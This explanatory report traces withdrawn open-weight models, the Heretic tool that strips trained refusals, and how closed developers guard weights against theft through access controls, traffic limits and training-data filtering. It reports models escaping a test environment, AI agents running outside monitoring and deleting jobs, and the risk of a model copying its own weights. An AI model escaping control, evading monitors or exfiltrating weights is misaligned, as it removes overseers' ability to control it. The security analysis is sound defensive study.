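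OctoAI was selling access to the model, so it had an interest in a good score. The test also measured offensive language, which a model can avoid while helping someone write malware. Still, nothing suggests that WizardLM-2 was more dangerous than models people could already download, so the failed recall probably did the public little harm.

### Whether it ever came back

Microsoft does not seem to have re-released WizardLM-2. In late 2024, Hugging Face's *WizardLM Team* page listed ten models, all older than WizardLM-2. By June 2026, Hugging Face's *WizardLM* page, which belongs to the account that had posted the apology, showed no public models. TechCrunch's *Tencent hires WizardLM team, a Microsoft AI group with an odd history* (2025) reported that the researchers appeared to have left for the Chinese company Tencent, which makes a re-release even less likely.

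Neither Microsoft nor the team has explained why the promised release didn't happen. The model may have failed the test, or Microsoft may have seen no point in publishing files that people already had. Microsoft can't have wanted to keep all of the work secret, because three months after the withdrawal the team was promoting a paper on how it produced WizardLM-2's training data.

People kept using the model after Microsoft took it down. One hobbyist merged alpindale's copy with five related models to tone down the "overly flowery and positive writing style" described on Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B-model_stock* page. Featherless' *WizardLM-2-8x22B* (2024) page still offered hosted access in May 2026, and alpindale's copy had 9,808 downloads in a month that summer, more than two years after the takedown.

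### GPT-4chan

Hugging Face, not the developer, withdrew GPT-4chan. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, built the model by fine-tuning GPT-J on millions of posts from /pol/, a 4chan board known for racism and extremism. In June 2022, he had it post on /pol/ through a bot without telling other users what it was. He also put the weights on Hugging Face for anyone to download.

More than 300 people signed a petition condemning the experiment. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, joined the argument on the model's page, which was unusual for the company. Hugging Face first restricted access and then disabled downloads because the model might cause harm.

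People kept sharing the weights as torrents and on the Internet Archive. With about 6 billion weights at 16 bits each, the model is 12 GB and takes 16 minutes to download at 100 megabits per second. Anyone without a copy could have made a similar model, because GPT-J was public and other researchers had published the collection of 4chan posts. People could likewise still make a model similar to Alpaca after Stanford withdrew its demo, because Stanford kept the training data online.

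### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway, a New York company, published Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022 and removed it 22 months later, when it was the most popular image model on Hugging Face. Stability AI, which had paid for the computing, had initially asked Hugging Face to take the model down as a leak of its intellectual property. According to Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)* thread, the site marked the model as disputed, then closed the matter when Stability AI's lawyers withdrew the request.

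A more serious objection came in December 2023, when the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the index of online images used to train the model, contained links to images of child sexual abuse. David Thiel, who wrote the report, argued that legitimate websites could stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion. PBS's *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos* describes the aim as making such a version disappear "from all but the darkest corners of the internet".

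Runway removed the model from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, the company called this a "planned deprecation" of research models it had not been maintaining. But days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, had asked Runway why the model was still available. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), by researchers who had put similar questions to the hosting sites, describes the removal as a likely response to their questions. Runway may well have planned to retire the model anyway and done it sooner because of the attention.

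Hugging Face told the researchers that it had not taken Stable Diffusion 1.5 down itself. It had not banned the model either, and within nine days another account was offering the same files there under almost the same name. Civitai, a site that specialises in image models, kept the model and hundreds of its derivatives. A spokesperson told the researchers that Civitai would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

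### VibeVoice

Microsoft withdrew another model in September 2025, this time because of how people had used it. VibeVoice turns text into speech and can produce a 90-minute conversation between four speakers. In its *VibeVoice* (2025) repository, Microsoft wrote that it had released the model on 25 August and then found people using it "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It gave no examples, but warned on the same page that realistic speech can help people commit fraud by impersonating others.

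According to a log kept by volunteers on GitHub, Microsoft took down the whole speech model project, including its models, by 4 September and restored the page a day later without the program that runs the model. Microsoft's notice, dated 5 September, mentions only the removal of that program. Microsoft did not restore the larger version of the model, which has 7 billion weights. It still links to the weights of the smaller one, which has 1.5 billion, but has disabled its demo.

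Users had saved all the missing parts. A user called aoi-ot uploaded the larger model to Hugging Face on 4 September, and Hugging Face's *VibeVoice* page, which was copied from that upload, was still up in August 2026. Volunteers also kept the program online, as Microsoft's permissive MIT licence allowed. They later added fine-tuning, which lets people adapt the model to new voices, so the version in circulation can do more than the one Microsoft had thought too easy to misuse.

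The maintainer of the copies on Hugging Face's *vibevoice-models* page says that Microsoft's safeguards, including a spoken disclaimer, an inaudible watermark and a log of requests, are all built into the weights. That can't be true of the log, because Microsoft doesn't see requests sent to private copies.

Microsoft kept publishing speech models, and in December 2025 it released a smaller VibeVoice model for real-time speech with a set of voices it supplied. It may since have withdrawn a third family of models, the Mage-Flow image models. 0dev's *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face* reports that their official pages stopped working in 2026 and that users began sharing mirrors, but Microsoft's reasons are unclear.

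### Meta's notice to the Heretic project

In May 2026 Meta acted against some derivatives of its open Llama models, though it has not withdrawn the Llama models themselves. Heretic is a free program that removes the refusals a developer trained into a model. Its creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models since its release in 2025, and had downloaded those models 13 million times. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reprinted the figures, which cover models from many developers, including Meta.

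A company acting for Meta emailed the Heretic project a legal notice. Heretic removed every Llama derivative from the repositories it controlled, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a summary of the project's statement. The statement's author played on the project's name, signing as "Chief Heretic" and announcing that the project was "recanting" the models.

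The grounds for Meta's notice are not public. Llama's licence allows derivatives on certain conditions. ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement* explains that Meta can end the licence of someone who breaks it and require them to delete the model and everything made from it. This gave Meta a stronger position than it had in 2023, when it sent copyright notices over LLaMA to people who had never agreed to its terms. Microsoft had no comparable power over WizardLM-2 or VibeVoice because it had released them under licences with hardly any conditions.

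Even so, the notice affected only a small share of the models it was presumably about. The Heretic project could delete its own uploads but not the models that other people had made with the program and posted under their own accounts. The removal also didn't stop anyone from making the deleted models again. The Financial Times altered Llama 3.3 with Heretic in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. Meta declined to comment on the newspaper's findings.

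### What a hosting site's cooperation achieves

Stable Diffusion 1.5 provides the best figures on how downloads change after a popular model is removed from its original page. People downloaded it from Runway's page more than 6 million times in the month before the removal, according to IEEE Spectrum. The replacement on Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page had 3.77 million downloads a month by April 2025 and 2.36 million that November. Monthly downloads had fallen by at least 37% after about eight months and by at least 60% after fifteen. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because the model was old and better ones were available, and some users must have moved to other copies.

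Many of these downloads are automatic. A program that uses the model contains the model's Hugging Face address and downloads the files when someone first runs it. After Runway deleted the page, these programs failed with an error until somebody changed the address. In 2025, a user called aki0327 mistook the error for a licence problem and asked on Hugging Face's forum for access to the model. Another user replied that the page no longer existed and gave the address of the replacement.

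Broken links like this mostly inconvenience people with harmless aims, such as students following an old tutorial, though they may also deter some casual misusers.

A host could make copies harder to find by banning the model itself, as Hugging Face did with GPT-4chan, instead of just letting the developer delete a page. Hugging Face also records a checksum for each large file, so it could search automatically for identical files under other names. But quantising or converting a model changes its checksums, so this search would find only unaltered copies. None of the developers who withdrew these models seems to have asked for such a search.

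A ban on one site also tends to move models to another. After pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people, and users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Stable Diffusion 1.5, by contrast, was still on Civitai after it disappeared from Hugging Face. Thiel's plan would have needed the main sites to act together and keep checking for new copies.

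Hosts also have to decide which models to remove. Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to produce malicious code or break into computers, but a model that simply no longer refuses requests may not break them. In October 2026, the site took down an altered version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had advertised for offensive hacking. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found that similar models remained, including others by the same person, and Hugging Face didn't explain why it treated them differently. In July, two months after Meta's notice to Heretic, the site had more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards.

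Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model's safeguards themselves, but that offering the results to everyone was unhelpful. The people who make these models also think Hugging Face matters. In a plan for surviving future takedowns, the Heretic Project gave itself its worst grade for access to models, because nearly all of them were on Hugging Face and only a few people had put copies on a Chinese site. Since Meta's notice, the project has set up a mirror of its program in Germany and is working on ways to keep its models available without depending on any one company.

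## Whether the weights of today's closed models could leak the same way

In 2023, Seger and colleagues forecast that model weights would leak often, because the files are small and easy to share. But as of 5 December 2026, there appears to be no public report of anyone leaking or stealing the weights of a closed model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

The forecast has had mixed success with other developers. Four well-known leaks (the original Stable Diffusion, NovelAI, LLaMA and SDXL 0.9) came in the year or so before Seger and colleagues published their paper in autumn 2023. Two more, Miqu and Llama 3.1 405B, followed within ten months, and no leak since seems to have become as well known. This count misses obscure leaks, but it doesn't suggest that leaks have become more frequent. One likely reason is that Meta, Stability AI and others began publishing weights openly, so outsiders held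 fewer restricted files.

Copies of a leaked model spread quickly because the files are small, but how often leaks start depends on who has access to them.

### What outsiders have taken from closed developers

Closed developers have lost other secrets, though none of the following cases is known to have involved weights. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing confidential documents about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts that Anthropic accidentally left details of the model in a public database before announcing it.

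The lack of reports is good evidence that nobody has put a closed flagship model on a torrent, because thousands of people would have noticed. It is much weaker evidence that nobody has stolen one. A government or competitor would want to keep stolen weights to itself, and the developer might not know about the theft or might not disclose it.

### Who holds the files

LLaMA, SDXL 0.9 and Miqu probably all leaked through people outside the companies who had authorized access to the files. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly avoid this risk by running their flagship models on machines that they or their cloud partners control, so a customer's employee, like the one who leaked Miqu, would have no weights to upload.

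NovelAI also kept its weights private, but an intruder stole them. Offering a model only as a hosted service removes the easiest route to a leak, but intruders or dishonest employees could still steal the weights.

Cloud partners add more places to attack. In February 2026, Anthropic said customers could use its main Claude models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as its own. Versions for American national security agencies ran on separate Amazon systems for secret and top secret work. A cloud company has stronger reasons to guard the files than an academic with a download link, because it could lose a very large customer. But its own staff maintain the machines, and Anthropic has to rely partly on that company's security.

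A newer possibility is that a model could copy its own weights out of the company. Seger and colleagues mentioned this in 2023 as one of the more speculative dangers, and Anthropic now assesses it in its risk reports. Models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment in July 2026, but Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* mentioned no loss of OpenAI's weights.

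### How size affects a theft

Developers of closed models don't publish their models' sizes, but Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 gives a rough idea of how much data a thief might have to move. It is 1.56 TB, 12 times as large as the biggest LLaMA model. A server with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could still send that much in 21 minutes, so size alone offers little protection.

A developer can use the large size of a model's weights to make them harder to steal by limiting how fast data may leave the machines that hold them. This works because a model's legitimate output is tiny compared with the model itself. If one server writes 10,000 tokens a second for all its users, at about 4 bytes per token, its replies total about 40 kB per second. The developer could cap the server at ten times that rate, 400 kB per second, without slowing anyone's answers.

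| Route out | Speed | Time for 1.56 TB |
|---|---|---|
| One server, no limit | 1.25 GB/s | 21 minutes |
| One server, with the limit | 400 kB/s | 45 days |
| 100 servers, each with the limit | 40 MB/s | 11 hours |

The last row assumes that a thief controls 100 servers and sends a different part of the model from each. The developer therefore has to monitor total traffic as well as limit each machine. The total here would be about ten times the normal traffic, which monitoring software should detect well before the transfer finished. The thief could shrink the files by quantising them first, but K3's weights already take up only about 4.5 bits each, and compressing them much further would damage the model.

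A limit on network traffic doesn't stop someone who can connect a drive to the machine from copying the weights. It also wouldn't have prevented the LLaMA leak, because Meta had built its download server to send the weights to outsiders as quickly as possible.

The size of the weights would also limit who could run a stolen model. Holding 1.56 TB in memory takes 20 processors with 80 GB each, which means using three standard eight-processor servers. At $2 per processor-hour, these would cost $48 an hour to rent. A company, a government or a criminal group with some money could easily afford that, but most hobbyists could not run the model at home as they did with LLaMA. They would have to wait for smaller derivatives or use a copy that someone else hosted.

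The thief would also need a program to run the model. Meta had published LLaMA's, but closed developers keep theirs private. This is probably a minor obstacle, because an intruder who reached the weights might well find the program too, and an engineer can work out much of a model's design from the dimensions of its tables of weights.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the American research institute RAND, sets out five levels of security, each defined by the attackers that a developer at that level could probably stop. The budgets in the table are rough limits on what such attackers would spend on one operation.

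| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Budget of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Individual professionals looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | $10 million |
| 5 | The same states' top-priority operations | $1 billion |

The people who leaked LLaMA and Miqu needed no budget or hacking skill because somebody had already given them or a colleague the files. The scale is more useful for closed models, whose attackers must first break in.

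Two people told the Financial Times for a report of 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 3 or just below it. Brianna Rosen, a former official at the US National Security Council who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither was fully at level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the report, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below level 3. This difference matters because a developer below level 3 might not reliably stop even criminals and insiders.

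Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said that RAND had made them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That is a reasonable objection to a precise rating, but Anthropic concedes that it can't promise to stop the most capable states. The protections for its strongest models are meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, explains that these protections don't cover sophisticated insiders, or government hackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says that no frontier developer meets that standard.

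The term "insider" is ambiguous. RAND's third level is supposed to stop insiders, but Anthropic excludes "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. These people could most easily do what Miqu's leaker did. Some employees of the cloud companies might also meet that definition.

### Anthropic's ten controls

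Anthropic lists ten controls on access to its weights, and several would have blocked the routes that earlier leakers used. One rejects sensitive requests from outside approved networks, even with valid credentials, whereas LLaMA's download link worked for anyone who had it. Another requires a second employee to approve access to the weights, so a person acting alone should not be able to take them.

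Other controls prevent anyone from writing the weights to storage outside the company's secure area, which guards against the kind of mistake that may have exposed Llama 3.1 405B just before its launch. Anthropic also divides its network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach another, which would have hindered the intruder who found NovelAI's weights along with its code. It limits outgoing traffic, allows only approved programs and devices, makes staff with special privileges log in again every hour, and uses software to look for unusual activity.

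Outsiders can't judge how well these controls work from Anthropic's descriptions of its own systems. The company withheld caveats about six of the ten controls from the public version of its August report and did not say which six. Some secrecy is sensible, because a list of weaknesses would help attackers.

The company's monitoring has also had gaps. In one incident, AI agents on a cluster with very sensitive resources ran outside its automated monitoring, and the company learned of them only because one deleted a large number of jobs. As far as is known, nobody took any weights. But the incident shows that activity on a sensitive system can go unnoticed until it disrupts something, which copying a file would not do.

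Anthropic expects weight theft to become harder to prevent because it keeps adding computing power from suppliers whose security varies, and because attackers are gaining better AI tools. Blocking other ways to copy its models' abilities also makes weight theft relatively more attractive. One such way is distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers without needing its weights. RAND warned in 2024 that adequate security might require far more investment than developers were making.

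### Unauthorised access to Mythos

In April 2026, unauthorised users got access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. They could only send requests to the model and did not obtain its weights, though Fortune's headline said they had "leaked" it.

Anthropic had offered the model to about 40 companies. David Lindner, Contrast Security's chief information security officer, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, so somebody was bound to leak it. The same reasoning applied to LLaMA, but Anthropic could cut off anyone who misused a password.

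The unauthorised users could reach Mythos for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to summaries of the August risk report by the blogger and by The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report doesn't name the group that the press described in April, but the two accounts appear to concern the same incident. At the time, Anthropic told reporters that it had no sign that its own systems were affected (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

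The leaker's link to LLaMA had also stopped working soon after it became widely known, but by then people had the files. Anthropic's action ended the unauthorised use the company had found, and it could check its logs to see what people had asked.

Cutting off access still left the users with whatever answers they had already received, and thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worried most that somebody could have used the access for distillation. Two weeks is also long enough to do harm with a model that is good at hacking, although the group reportedly didn't use it for attacks. Anthropic acted within 90 minutes of finding out, but finding out took far longer.

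### What developers must report

A developer that loses its weights doesn't always have to tell anyone. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. But the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

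SB 53 does more about prevention. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer, and they can face penalties if they don't follow what they published. The law does not set a minimum standard for that protection.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have required developers to report a theft or accidental release of weights that showed an increased risk of serious harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, rather than California's 15 days, but a theft that has not yet injured anyone probably won't count in New York either.

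The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter. Developers that sign it agree to send the EU's AI Office a first report within five days of learning about a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the removal of model weights. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral have signed, while Meta refused. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents and protect their weights whether or not they sign the code.

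The code's security rules don't apply to a model that is less capable than one the public can already download, so they wouldn't require Mistral to guard a model like Miqu today. This seems sensible, since a thief would gain little from such a model, but the exemption will cover more capable models as open ones improve.

None of these rules treats a deliberate open release as an incident. California requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and the EU code ends the duty to protect weights once the developer has made them public. The rules also don't generally require a public announcement after a theft. California plans to publish only anonymous yearly summaries of the incident reports it receives, so the public could still first learn of a stolen model from a newspaper or the thief.

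### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the weights

If weights leak, the only safeguards left are those built into the model, and fine-tuning can usually remove trained refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested removing text about dangerous biology from the training data instead, so that the model would never learn it.

In the first stage, their filter searched the training documents for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. More than 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms, and the filter kept them without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled examples selected which of the rest to remove. This stage matters because an ordinary medical article may also contain words such as "pathogen". The filtering took less than 1% of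 the computing used to train the model.

The team trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They used unfiltered data for one and filtered the data in different ways for others. One stricter filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had flagged, about 8% of the main training data. The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. They had trained the unfiltered model until it scored about 50%, compared with 25% for guessing.

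The filtered models did poorly on this test but matched the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, as someone with leaked weights might. The filtering remained effective after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Previous safeguards, which developers add after the main training, typically fail within a few hundred steps.

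That is a big improvement, but the attack took little computing power. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per weight for each token, so the longest attack needed about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ calculations. One A100 processor could do that in roughly a day. The attack used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. A government that stole a model could run a far longer attack, and the experiment doesn't show how well the filtered models would resist it.

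The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. A thief could therefore connect a stolen model to a search engine and let it look up what it had not learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues found that another method, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful topics, helped against this. But none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

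How well filtering works on larger models is also uncertain. Casper and colleagues report that another team found one version ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss, and suggest that the filter's details may matter. In their reading of the research, filtering works best when it removes a whole field of technical knowledge, but it does little to stop a model from being rude or agreeing to harmful requests. They consider it an open question whether filtering can work for computer security, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

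A developer has to filter the data before training, since filtering can't protect a model that has already leaked. Filtering would also remove knowledge the developer may want to sell, because hospitals and drug companies have legitimate uses for a model that understands dangerous viruses. A developer could train an unfiltered version to serve them under supervision, but the weights of that version would be the ones most worth stealing.
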